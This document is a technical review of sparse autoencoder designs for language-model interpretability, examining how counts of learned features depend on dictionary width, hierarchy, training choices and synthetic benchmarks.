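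The growth exponent depends just as much on the designer's choices. Raising the number of children per parent from 16 to 64 increases the width from 17,000 to 65,000 and gives an exponent of 0 for parents, 0.52 for the summed rank and 1 for all latents. If the designer instead quadruples the number of parents and keeps 16 children for each, all three exponents are 1, provided the latents stay live. A constant number of parents may therefore only mean that the designer used the extra width for children.

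The designer also sets a minimum for the overlap between siblings. Sixteen directions in 4 dimensions can't all be perpendicular, and by the Welch bound at least one pair has a cosine of 0.45 or more in absolute value. For 64 directions in 8 dimensions, the figure is 0.33. Siblings in the design by Muchane and colleagues never fire together, so this overlap causes no interference between them. It would still raise any estimate of superposition based on decoder overlap, regardless of what the network does.

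Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, give a real example of a latent count fixed in advance. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on image representations from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. In the hierarchical SAE, they found 361 families of 16 children each, or 6,137 latents including the parents. These numbers were identical for all three random seeds because the architecture set them. A TopK autoencoder has no built-in families, so they inferred its hierarchy from which latents fire together. That hierarchy contained 2,120 latents on average, with a standard deviation of 42. The TopK count is more informative, even though it is less stable, because it could have changed with the data.

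### What makes one latent the child of another

A hierarchy is only worth counting if its parents and children are actually related. Researchers often treat one latent as the parent of another if it fires on nearly all the inputs where the other fires. *Tree SAE* calls this activation coverage and shows two ways it can mislead.

A latent that fires very often covers many others by default. One such latent fired on 20% of tokens and had no recognisable meaning, but it perfectly covered at least ten interpretable latents. A latent can also cover another by firing weakly. In a Tree SAE trained on GPT-2, a latent for expressions of time such as "today" and "morning" fired at low values on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for these political words was its child by the coverage test.

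*Tree SAE* therefore adds a reconstruction condition. Let $c$ be the direction of the child's concept, which the method estimates with a linear probe trained to detect when the child latent fires. If $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the decoder directions of the parent and child, all of length 1, the score is

$$S = \min(c \cdot d_c,\; c \cdot d_p)$$

The score is high only if both latents point partly along the concept. The political latent fails because the time latent contributes almost nothing to its concept. The coverage test is still necessary because, for a latent that fires on "Monday", a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe better than the time latent did, and only coverage rules out the prefix latent as a parent.

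The condition depends on what the probe learns. In the earlier examples, an input with a child contains $f_0 + f_1$, and a faithful parent and child each have a cosine of 0.71 with this sum. But a probe trained only to separate the child from its siblings could point along $f_1$ alone, and a faithful parent would then score 0. The probes in *Tree SAE* are trained to separate tokens with the child from all other tokens, most of which lack the parent too, so using both parts can help.

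### How Tree SAE combines the two conditions

A Tree SAE arranges its latents in levels and assigns each latent to a parent at an earlier level or to an imaginary root. The program sets a latent's value to zero unless its parent is active, which guarantees coverage. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the first level, the first two levels and so on, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder.

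A short calculation shows how this loss encourages the reconstruction condition. Suppose the parent and child directions are perpendicular and have cosines $S_p$ and $S_c$ with the child's concept. The parent alone leaves a squared error of $1 - S_p^2$, and the two together leave $1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2$. A standard loss includes only the second error. This error is 0 when $S_p = 0$ and $S_c = 1$, so the standard loss does not penalize a parent unrelated to its child. The nested loss adds the two errors, which gives 1 in that case and 0.5 when both cosines are 0.71.

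The nested loss reaches its minimum of 0 when the parent takes over the child's concept completely and the child contributes nothing. The proof in *Tree SAE* allows for this outcome but covers only the case of one child. With several children, the best parent represents something like the average of their concepts, as in feature hedging.

The number of children per parent can change during training. At intervals of at least 3,000 steps, the program adds up the reconstruction error on the tokens where each parent fires, then moves dead latents to the parents with the most error per child. Latents that are still dead halfway through training move to the root, where they can fire freely. A parent that fires often or reconstructs badly therefore gets more children, whether or not the network distinguishes more kinds of what the parent represents. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues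 (2026) also learn the parent-child links during training, but between the latents of several autoencoders trained together.

The main tests used layer 5 of GPT-2 small and 24,576 latents, with an L0 between 32 and 80. The baselines were TopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit autoencoders. The Tree SAEs had about as little splitting and absorption as the Matryoshka autoencoders and much less than TopK, and they reconstructed the activations better than either. Their latents overlapped slightly more than the Matryoshka latents by the highest-cosine measure. Many more of their parent-child pairs met both conditions, and siblings fired together less than 3% of the time.

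Tests with 6,144 and 49,152 latents gave similar results. Tree SAE had less splitting and absorption than the Matryoshka design at the smallest width and about the same at the largest. L0 rose in proportion to width, from 8 to 64, so these results mix the effects of width and sparsity. The results are also all quality scores, and *Tree SAE* does not report a feature count at any width or the number of parents with at least one genuine child.

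Level sizes would in any case have shaped such a count. The two-level version has 6,144 latents in its first level, and the four-level version has 1,536. Both have 24,576 latents in total and describe the same layer of the same network, but counting first-level latents would give a fourfold difference. Moving dead latents to busier parents also pushes the live count toward the width. In a four-level run, the share of dead latents fell to almost zero, while 8% of the latents in one level were dead without this step. (*Tree SAE* nevertheless lists a high number of dead latents as a weakness of the design.)

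### Choosing latents one at a time

The Matching Pursuit SAE, introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, has no parents or children in its architecture. It tries to separate the levels of a hierarchy by changing how the encoder chooses latents. Instead of computing all the values at once, the encoder starts with the whole vector as its residual, which is the part still to explain, and repeats three steps:

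1. It finds the latent whose direction $d$ has the largest inner product with the residual $r$.
2. It gives this latent the value $d \cdot r$.
3. It subtracts $(d \cdot r)\,d$ from the residual.

The new residual is perpendicular to $d$, so the next latent must explain something $d$ could not. If parents and children lie along perpendicular directions, as Park and colleagues found, the encoder can subtract the parent's component and then search the remainder for the child.

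The earlier example of absorption shows when this helps. If the parent has strength 2 and the child has strength 1, the input is $2f_0 + f_1$. A faithful dictionary reconstructs it exactly in two steps. An absorbed dictionary has the latents $f_0$ and $(f_0 + f_1)/\sqrt{2}$, and a standard encoder can also reconstruct the input exactly from these, with the values 1 and 1.41. The Matching Pursuit encoder chooses the combined latent first, because its inner product with the input is 2.12 and the parent's is 2. Subtracting it removes $1.5f_0 + 1.5f_1$, which is more of the child than the input contains. A squared error of 0.25 remains after the second step, so the faithful dictionary has the lower loss.

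The advantage disappears if the parent and child always have the same strength, because the absorbed dictionary then reconstructs $f_0 + f_1$ in one step while the faithful one needs two. Choosing latents based on the residual therefore protects against absorption only when the strengths of related features vary enough. The uniqueness result by Peng and colleagues depends on a similar condition.

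Most of the experiments used vision models. On four of these models, with dictionary widths 25 times the number of dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAE explained more variance than standard autoencoders with the same number of active latents. A preliminary language test used a small model trained on children's stories, with a dictionary four times as wide as the residual stream and 100 active latents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* gives no feature count for either the vision or the language experiments, and since each setting has only one width, the results can't show whether a count would grow with dictionary width.

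In both settings, the Matching Pursuit SAE had more overlap between latents than ReLU and TopK autoencoders across the whole dictionary, but less among latents active on the same input. Overlap was measured as the largest sum of absolute cosines between one latent and a group of others. The encoder can tolerate near-duplicates because subtracting one of them leaves little for the others to reconstruct. Counting latents with similar directions as one would therefore reduce the total more for this design than for a standard autoencoder, even if the near-duplicates fire on different inputs.

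*From Flat to Hierarchical* also measured the effective rank of the latents' joint activity, which is high when many different combinations of latents are in use. On the vision models, this rank kept growing as the encoder took more steps, which the paper interprets as a sign of real structure in the representations. On the language model, however, it rose and then fell. Researchers can change the number of steps after training, so any count based on active latents would also depend on the number they choose.

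In later tests, the Matching Pursuit SAE reconstructed its inputs well but did not learn a clean hierarchy. In the GPT-2 comparison in *Tree SAE*, it had the best reconstruction but more splitting and absorption than even the TopK baseline. SynthSAEBench found a similar mismatch on synthetic data. Grandien and colleagues searched for families among the Matching Pursuit SAE's latents in the same way as for TopK, and found none on CLIP and only one on image representations from the multimodal model Gemma 4. A count of parents would therefore be 0 or 1, which reflects how rarely related latents fire together in this design and is little evidence about the network.

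### Parents as the unit to count

A proponent of hierarchical autoencoders could argue that the parent latents are not arbitrary even if the number of children is. General latents fire often, so training provides more data for learning them, and different runs may all produce a "dog" latent even if they divide the breeds differently. The number of parents that recur across runs would then matter more than the total number of latents.

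The best support comes from a translation test by Muchane and colleagues. They had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. The English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight latents in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the standard one. For all six language pairs, the hierarchical SAE had 0.7 to 0.9 more shared latents on average. This suggests that it has fewer duplicates, such as separate latents for English and French full stops, which would inflate a feature count. But each comparison was within a single trained dictionary, so the test doesn't show that another run would find the same parents.

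Results on random seeds give indirect support. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, latents that failed to recur across seeds fired less often than stable ones. Parents usually fire more often than their children. But firing rate is only a rough measure of generality, since a latent for the single word "the" would also fire often.

Grandien and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, with mixed results. In the hierarchies they inferred for Matryoshka autoencoders on CLIP, the number of parents was clearly steadier across seeds (99, with a standard deviation of 2) than the number of latents in the hierarchy (1,012, with a standard deviation of 99). For TopK autoencoders, the number of parents varied more than the number of latents, by about 7% compared with 2%. These figures come from three seeds and cover only totals, so they don't show whether the same parents recur.

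The parents may also not be more general than their children. In the hierarchical SAE on CLIP, almost none of the children were more specific than their parents, as measured by the similarity of the images that activated each latent. Many latents had no clear meaning. The language examples from Muchane and colleagues look much better, but they were selected, and the design may suit image representations less well. Establishing parents as the unit to count would require training several hierarchical autoencoders on the same language-model layer with different numbers of parents, then matching the parents across runs by both their directions and the inputs that activate them.

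## Evidence from language models as the dictionary grows

Bussmann and colleagues provide most of the evidence that Matryoshka autoencoders degrade less than standard ones as the dictionary grows. They first fitted standard autoencoders with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents to the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of the small model trained on children's stories.

To follow latents from one width to the next, Bussmann and colleagues compared the activations of two latents on the tokens where the one from the wider dictionary fired, and linked them if the similarity exceeded 0.6. In the resulting trees, broad latents in narrow dictionaries link to several specialised latents in wider ones. When a latent had more than one possible parent, the program kept only the most similar. The number of families in a tree therefore depends partly on these rules, and Bussmann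 and colleagues warn against reading the trees as a full description of the model.

The general latent for female words had gaps in the standard dictionary with 1,000 latents but none in a Matryoshka dictionary 25 times as wide with the same average sparsity. However, this is a single selected example.

### Gemma-2-2B at one width

The larger experiment used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka autoencoders with 65,536 latents and five prefixes on 500 million tokens, at L0 values from 20 to 320. They compared these with six standard designs from SAEBench, using the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

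| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption on the first-letter task | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |

The Matryoshka autoencoder almost eliminated absorption but explained two percentage points less variance. The lost variance may have had little effect on the language model's predictions, since at higher L0 the model predicted text about as well from the Matryoshka reconstructions as from the standard ones. The Matryoshka latents also isolated concepts better. In one test, removing the latents for one class made a classifier for that class worse but had little effect on most classifiers for other classes.

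Over all 26 letters, the last row of the table amounts to roughly 26 latents for the Matryoshka autoencoder and 78 for BatchTopK. But both dictionaries still have 65,536 latents, so the Matryoshka autoencoder has about 52 more available to represent other things. Less splitting therefore changes what the latents represent, but not necessarily how many are live.

Suppose, as a rough guess, that BatchTopK splits every feature into three. Its 65,536 latents would then cover about 21,800 features, or 9.5 per dimension instead of 28. This would greatly reduce the estimated degree of superposition, but the layer would still have many more features than dimensions. The guess probably overstates how much BatchTopK splits features, because first letters are unusually general features with thousands of children, and most latents have far fewer cases to split.

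### Quality at three widths

Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, averaging the results over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160. As the dictionaries grew, the Matryoshka autoencoders improved or stayed the same on almost every measure, while the other designs often got worse. Karvonen and colleagues similarly conclude from SAEBench that larger dictionaries generally reconstruct better and have more interpretable latents, but that designs without a hierarchy can become worse at isolating concepts as they grow.

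These results limit the growth exponent for the first-letter features. The splitting measure can't fall below one latent per letter, so the Matryoshka average of about one at 65,536 latents means the count can't have grown appreciably from 4,096. The BatchTopK average of three allows an exponent of at most log 3 / log 16 = 0.40 over the same range. Nesting therefore seems to stabilise the count of main latents for these 26 features.

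The published quality scores hold steady as the dictionary widens, but the number of live latents could still keep growing. Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 latents has one complete latent for each first letter and uses all the others for particular words and phrases. Quadrupling the width adds 49,152 latents, also for words and phrases. If the letter latents stay whole, both dictionaries score perfectly on splitting and absorption, yet the number of live latents grows in proportion to width, with a growth exponent of 1.

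Growth of this kind would not be an artifact if the added latents matched features that the smaller dictionary had missed. *SynthSAEBench* recommends testing with fewer latents than true features, on the grounds that autoencoders for language models are always narrower than the unknown number of features. If so, a plateau should not yet have appeared at any width. But the paper supports this claim by citing the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, which used standard autoencoders, and a Matryoshka control should check the counts that those autoencoders produce.

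### When scores agree but latents don't

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a quality score can stay almost constant while the latents change. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. Absorption was often lower with less data.

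Yet most of the individual latents did not match. In the 5-million-token run, 2.2% of the latents passed the matching test that Paulo and Belrose had used, rising to 16.9% with 25 million tokens and 28.9% with 50 million. For ReLU autoencoders, the share rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. More training may not remove all of the mismatch, since even full training runs produce some different latents when they start from different seeds.

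The result also depends on what counts as a match. If a match only requires the encoder and decoder to give the same partner, however dissimilar the directions are, the share for the 5-million-token BatchTopK run is 66.6%, thirty times as high. Some of these weaker matches are clearly wrong. In one ReLU example, both directions paired a latent for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code.

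The amount of training data matters for comparisons across widths because a wider dictionary spreads the same data over more latents. With 500 million tokens and an L0 of 40, an average latent fires about 4.9 million times during training in a dictionary of 4,096 latents, but only about 305,000 times in one of 65,536. A lower share of matched latents in the wider dictionary could therefore mean that it was trained too briefly. Ghosh and colleagues also trained Matryoshka autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, but their main matching results are for ReLU and BatchTopK, and they compare dictionaries of the same width. Matching the narrower Matryoshka dictionary to the wider one would come much closer to measuring a growth exponent.

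### The series inside one dictionary

A single trained Matryoshka autoencoder contains smaller autoencoders of several widths. In an appendix, Bussmann and colleagues evaluated the first 2,304, 4,608, 9,216, 18,432 and all 36,864 latents of one as separate autoencoders. The average L0 rose only from 22 to 32 across these sizes. For comparison, they trained five BatchTopK autoencoders with the same widths and L0 values.

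The BatchTopK autoencoders explained more variance at every size, but their advantage in preserving the language model's predictions shrank as the prefixes grew. The last 18,432 latents in the Matryoshka dictionary doubled its size but added only about three active latents per token, so each fired on average on roughly one token in 6,000. The number of live latents could therefore nearly double while a count weighted by firing rate hardly changed.

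Bussmann and colleagues also looked for redundancy by training a meta-SAE, as Leask and colleagues had done, on the decoder directions of each dictionary and each prefix. Each meta-SAE had one latent for every four directions and used about four latents to reconstruct each direction. For the largest dictionaries, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. The BatchTopK figure rose with dictionary size, while the Matryoshka figure stayed fairly constant.

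This is good evidence that widening a standard dictionary adds more shared structure than widening a Matryoshka one. But constant redundancy does not produce a constant count. If 40% of the latents were redundant at every size, the number of non-redundant latents would still grow in proportion to the dictionary. A lower meta-SAE score might also come from hedging, which can add small corrections for many features to one latent's direction. Four meta-latents could not describe all of those corrections.

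### The missing count of live latents

The number of live latents is the easiest count to obtain, but it depends heavily on training methods. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that up to 90% of latents died in tests without countermeasures. With the encoder initialized as the transpose of the decoder and an auxiliary loss added for dead latents, only 7% were dead even in a dictionary of 16 million.

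One autoencoder, which Shi and colleagues note was trained on GPT-4 activations, has about 15 million live latents. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary was twice as wide but had about 12 million. The difference may have more to do with how the autoencoders were trained than with the two language models. If a training method keeps 93% of latents alive at every width, the live count grows in proportion to width (an exponent of 1), whatever the network represents.

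Matryoshka autoencoders normally use the same kind of auxiliary loss, so a live count for them would have the same weakness. They may also lose latents for a separate reason, since in *SynthSAEBench* some latents still died at low L0 even with an auxiliary term for each prefix. A lower live count than a standard autoencoder's might therefore reflect failed training rather than less duplication.

No one seems to have counted live latents at different dictionary widths yet for Matryoshka autoencoders on a language model. Bussmann and colleagues do not report such counts. The public collection *a bunch of matryoshka saes* has only one width, 32,768, with prefixes starting at 128 latents, so it can't show how the live count changes with width.

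The autoencoders in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) could supply evidence on how feature counts change as the dictionary grows. The paper describes Matryoshka autoencoders for the residual stream of five Gemma 3 models, with widths of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents at four depths in each model. For one combination of width and L0, it also includes autoencoders trained with different random seeds. It plots how often the latents fire but gives no totals of live or matched latents by width. It lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka training helps to resolve feature splitting.

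Since the weights are public, other researchers could do the counting, but they would have to allow for two design choices. One is sparsity. *Beyond a Bag of Features* gives target L0 ranges of roughly 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150, so two dictionaries in the same range can differ twofold in L0. The other is an extra penalty on latents that fire very often. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version of this penalty removes every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. A feature present on 20% of tokens would then need at least two latents to cover all its cases, even if it were simple.

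Feature counts at different widths do exist for a related method outside language modelling. *How does My Model Fail?* (2025) uses Matryoshka transcoders to find features linked to failures of physical plausibility. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. The number of features that passed a strict relevance test rose from 170 with 1,024 latents to 1,896 with 16,384, so the count grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.87.

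Between 94% and 98% of the latents were active at every size, which puts the exponent for active latents between 0.98 and 1.02. Nesting didn't stop the count from growing here. However, the paper describes these sizes as nested, and if they are prefixes of one dictionary, the active count must grow with prefix size almost automatically. The relevant features are more informative because their share of the dictionary fell with width, though only from about 17% to 12%.

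### How unevenly the latents matter

Another kind of count is the number of latents an autoencoder needs to reach a given error. This number depends on the network as well as on the experimenter's choices. For instance, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that autoencoders with 32 active latents needed more total latents to reach the same error on larger models in the GPT-4 family.

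*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) provides data for a count of this kind. It compares two ways to get a single dictionary that still works when a user keeps only the most important part. The first trains a standard TopK autoencoder, sorts its latents by average squared activation, and keeps only the top of the list. The second trains a Matryoshka autoencoder with prefixes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. Both use an early layer of Gemma-2-2B and 50 million training tokens.

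In the standard autoencoders, a latent's importance fell roughly as a power law in its rank $r$, proportional to $r^{-s}$. The exponent $s$ was between 1.03 and 1.27 when importance was measured by average squared activation, and between 1.00 and 1.20 when it was measured by how often a latent fired. Importance fell faster than the power law predicts among the least important latents. It fell somewhat less steeply in wider dictionaries.

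A power law has no natural point at which the features end. To get a count, one must choose a cutoff, such as the number of top latents that account for 90% of the total importance. The effect of width then depends strongly on $s$:

| Exponent $s$ | Latents needed for 90%, of 16,384 | Latents needed for 90%, of 65,536 | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | about 5,900 | about 20,400 | 0.90 |
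| 1.27 | about 550 | about 860 | 0.32 |

These figures assume an exact power law, so they are not estimates for Gemma. They show that a count can range from fairly stable to almost proportional to width within the range of exponents Peter and Søgaard measured. The flatter decline in wider dictionaries would raise the growth exponent further. But Peter and Søgaard also increased the number of active latents in proportion to width, from 64 to 256, so their data can't separate the effect of width from the effect of having more active latents.

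With only part of the dictionary kept, the Matryoshka autoencoder had lower reconstruction error than a standard autoencoder with sorted latents at every size tested, and it preserved the language model's predictions better. At full size, the two performed about equally well. The nested dictionary therefore concentrates more of the useful information in its early latents, as its training loss is designed to encourage.

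The sorted dictionaries also showed a possible effect of splitting. The best 16,000 latents from a 65,000-latent standard dictionary did better than a dictionary trained with only 16,000, but worse than the best 16,000 from a 32,000-latent dictionary. Peter and Søgaard think splitting spreads the importance of one feature over several latents, so a fixed number of latents captures less of it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by matching the latents.

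They found a related pattern in the Matryoshka dictionary, where each latent's five nearest neighbours mostly came from its own group, with clear breaks at the prefix boundaries. The inner latents thus have few near-duplicates in the outer groups. But similar latents can still accumulate within a group, and the outermost group makes up half of this dictionary.

The outer latents were also harder to interpret. Peter and Søgaard had a language model predict each latent's activations from a written description. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.74 for the innermost group and 0.57 for the outermost. If only interpretable latents count as features, widening the dictionary would add fewer features than latents.

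Overall, the Matryoshka latents were less interpretable than the standard ones. Bussmann and colleagues, who trained on ten times as much data, found the two about equally interpretable on layer 12. Undertraining may explain part of the difference between the two results, since few latents had settled after 50 million tokens in the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues.

### The core of 197 latents

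*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports a much smaller number. Its method looks for a compact set of latents, called the core, that remains useful when the rest of the autoencoder is retrained from random weights. Seven rounds of training on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, produced a core of 197. Because of how the method selects the core, this figure cannot be read as the number of features left after removing all redundancy.

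The first core comes from an existing Matryoshka autoencoder in the SAEBench collection. Each later round works as follows:

1. The program copies the encoder directions of the current core into a new autoencoder and freezes them. Everything else, including the core's decoder directions, starts from random values.
2. It trains the new autoencoder with the nested loss, using the core in every prefix. The core has no sparsity limit, while the other latents share a limit of 320 active per token on average.
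3. For each latent in the core or the first prefix, it estimates how strongly the latent affects the language model's next-token loss.
4. It ranks these latents and keeps the smallest set whose scores add up to 90% of the total. This set is the next core.

The score in step 3 uses the gradient $g$, which gives the direction in activation space that changes the next-token loss fastest. If a latent has the value $a$ and its decoder direction, scaled to length 1, is $\bar d$, its effect on one token is approximately

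$$|a\,(g \cdot \bar d)|$$

The program calculates this for many tokens and takes a high percentile, such as the 99th, as the latent's score. After the seventh round, the final core contains only the latents in both the sixth and seventh cores.

The control experiment supports the claim that this procedure finds something useful. The new autoencoder kept using the distilled core, but when the researchers froze 197 random encoder directions instead, it gradually stopped using them. Autoencoders trained with the distilled core also matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders on several SAEBench measures, including absorption, over a range of L0 values, but their interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values.

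The method itself limits the size of the core, because only latents in the first prefix or the previous core can enter the ranking. In the initial dictionary, that is 2,048 latents out of 65,536, so almost 97% of the dictionary is excluded before scoring. The method also favours common features. With the 99th percentile as the score, a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens in the experiments by Bricken and colleagues, so a perfect latent for it would be excluded if it were equally rare here.

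The 90% threshold matters just as much. If the scores of 2,048 candidates fell in proportion to $1/r$, a threshold of 80% would keep about 400 of them, 90% would keep about 900, and 95% about 1,360. In the experiments, reconstruction kept improving as the threshold rose from 10% to 100%, with no clear point where more latents stopped helping. The 90% threshold was a practical compromise because it performed almost as well as keeping every candidate.

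Sparsity also affected how many latents carried over from one core to the next. In shorter trials of four rounds, few did when the limit on active latents was between 20 and 80. Many more did at 160 and 320, and at 640 training failed after the first round. The researchers chose 320 partly because it gave a stable core. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 for most purposes, and much of that range is where few latents carried over.

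Taking the latents common to the last two cores is a weaker test of recurrence than matching latents across seeds. The seventh autoencoder received the directions in the sixth core as frozen copies rather than learning them itself, so those latents only had to remain useful. Requiring latents to survive three rounds instead of two would have either left the number at 197 or reduced it.

A total of 197 features would also be implausibly low. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, so all 197 features could have perpendicular directions, with more than 2,100 dimensions left over. Yet each autoencoder built on the core trains 65,339 other latents to reconstruct what the core leaves out.

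## Tests on synthetic data with a known number of features

A core of 197 latents is probably far too small, but nobody can say by how much without a list of Gemma-2-2B's features. With synthetic data, researchers have that list because they define the features themselves. They choose each feature's direction, how often it is active and with which others, then add up the active directions to make artificial activation vectors. They train an autoencoder only on these vectors, and can then compare its latents with the true features one by one to see whether the count is too high or too low.

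Two large studies from 2026 tested Matryoshka autoencoders on synthetic data with a known number of features. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents in one study and recovered hardly any features in the other. Neither study's main experiment gave the autoencoder more latents than there were features, which is when overcounting would show.

### 16,384 features in 768 dimensions

The data in *SynthSAEBench* have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or 21.3 features per dimension. The program makes each input in four steps:

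1. It draws a set of active features, with weak random correlations between them.
2. It switches off every child whose parent is inactive, and keeps at most one child of each parent.
3. It gives each remaining feature a strength. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
4. It adds up the features' directions, weighted by their strengths.

The hierarchy covers 10,880 features in 128 trees, in which each parent has four children. The other 5,504 features have no parent or children. The most common features are active on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. On average, 34 features are active at once.

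The autoencoders have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. *SynthSAEBench* compares five designs: the original sparsity penalty, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. It trains each on 200 million inputs, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five random seeds.

The main score for directions is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). A program pairs latents with features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages over the pairs. With $M$ latents, $N$ features, latent directions $d_j$ and feature directions $f_i$, all of length 1,

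$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(M,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |d_j \cdot f_i|$$

Uniqueness is closer to a count. It is the number of different features that are nearest to at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. If half the latents were duplicates, uniqueness would be about 0.5. But a latent's nearest feature can still be far from it. By my calculation, 4,096 random directions would pick out about 3,600 different features, giving a uniqueness of 0.88, even though the typical cosine between a direction and its nearest feature would be only 0.15. The F1 score helps detect this because it measures whether each latent fires on the same inputs as its nearest feature.

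Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and F1, although they explained relatively little of the variance. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain information that even the best latents don't capture. Matryoshka autoencoders also stayed ahead under different correlations, firing rates and hierarchy depths.

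One exception occurred when the features' strengths varied much more from input to input. Every design's MCC then improved, and the original sparsity penalty had the highest. *SynthSAEBench* does not explain that ranking, but the general improvement is consistent with the uniqueness theorem by Peng and colleagues, which requires strengths to vary.

A dictionary can score well on this benchmark even if its feature count is wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds an artificial "oracle" to the same benchmark. This dictionary consists of the first 4,096 true directions with exactly the right activations. Its MCC and F1 are both 1, but it contains only 5.3 features per dimension, while the true figure is 21.3. Every autoencoder in *SynthSAEBench* has the same width, so the results also can't be used to estimate a growth exponent.

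### Dead latents and interference

Ranking these designs by their number of live latents would almost reverse their ranking by how well the latents match the true features. Matching Pursuit autoencoders had no dead latents in any setting, but their latents matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders matched them best overall but had the most trouble with dead latents, especially at an L0 of 15. The latents counted as dead did fire occasionally, so checking more inputs would have raised the live count without any change to the autoencoder.

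*SynthSAEBench* also tested the designs under increasing superposition by putting the same 16,384 features into spaces ranging from 1,536 dimensions down to 256. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and most designs explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit autoencoders explained more, but their MCC and F1 fell. They were using the accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction without learning the features.

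A rough calculation shows how this is possible. The Matching Pursuit encoder repeatedly picks the latent that best fits what is left of the input. Among 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, the best has a cosine of about 0.22 with any given vector, so subtracting the vector's component along it removes about 5% of the squared length. With the same number of directions in 1,536 dimensions, this removes less than 1%. When directions far outnumber dimensions, an encoder can therefore easily reconstruct inputs from meaningless directions, provided that it can search again after each step.

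The overlap between the benchmark's features is a poor guide to how many there are. On average, a feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature is about 0.15. For random directions, this figure grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features, and it shrinks with more dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much. That would be more than 400,000 features per dimension, compared with 21 in the benchmark.

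### 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used simpler data and found much worse recovery. Their 3,200 features have random directions in 100 dimensions and are active independently of one another, with no hierarchy. On average, 20 are active on each input. The autoencoders were given the correct number of latents, 3,200, and the correct target L0, 20, neither of which is known for a language model.

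In the constant setting, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In the uneven setting, features fired on between about 6% of inputs and three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7–9%. The features those three designs recovered were almost all among the most common, though the Matryoshka autoencoder found slightly more features of moderate frequency and missed some of the most common ones.

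The features fire at uneven rates, and the most common 9% account for about 59% of all activity. An autoencoder can therefore explain much of the variance with these features alone and approximate the rest with directions that match no particular feature.

As a feature count, 7–9% is roughly 220 to 290 features, or 2 to 3 per dimension instead of the true 32. TopK's 43% is nearly 1,400, or about 14 per dimension. If almost all the latents were live, however, counting live latents would have given close to the correct 3,200 for every design, but only because the experimenters had set the width to that number.

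### Why the two studies disagree

| | *SynthSAEBench* | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Features per dimension | 21.3 | 32 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Active features per input | 34 | 20 |
| Average highest cosine with another feature | 0.15 | about 0.36 |
| Hierarchy and correlation | yes | no |

Hierarchy is the obvious explanation. Nesting protects parent features from absorption, but independent features have no parents or children. On such data, a Matryoshka autoencoder still has to reconstruct every input from a small prefix, and this constraint brings no benefit. Correlation probably matters less, because the Matryoshka lead in *SynthSAEBench* also held when the features were uncorrelated.

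But hierarchy can't fully explain the disagreement between the two studies. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, and Matryoshka came last there too. They measured the average cosine between each feature and its closest latent. With 20 active latents, it was 0.31 for Matryoshka, 0.32 for BatchTopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.64 for TopK. With 100, Matryoshka rose to 0.38 and TopK to 0.83. *SynthSAEBench* does not test plain TopK, so TopK's first place doesn't contradict its results, but the two studies rank the other three designs differently.

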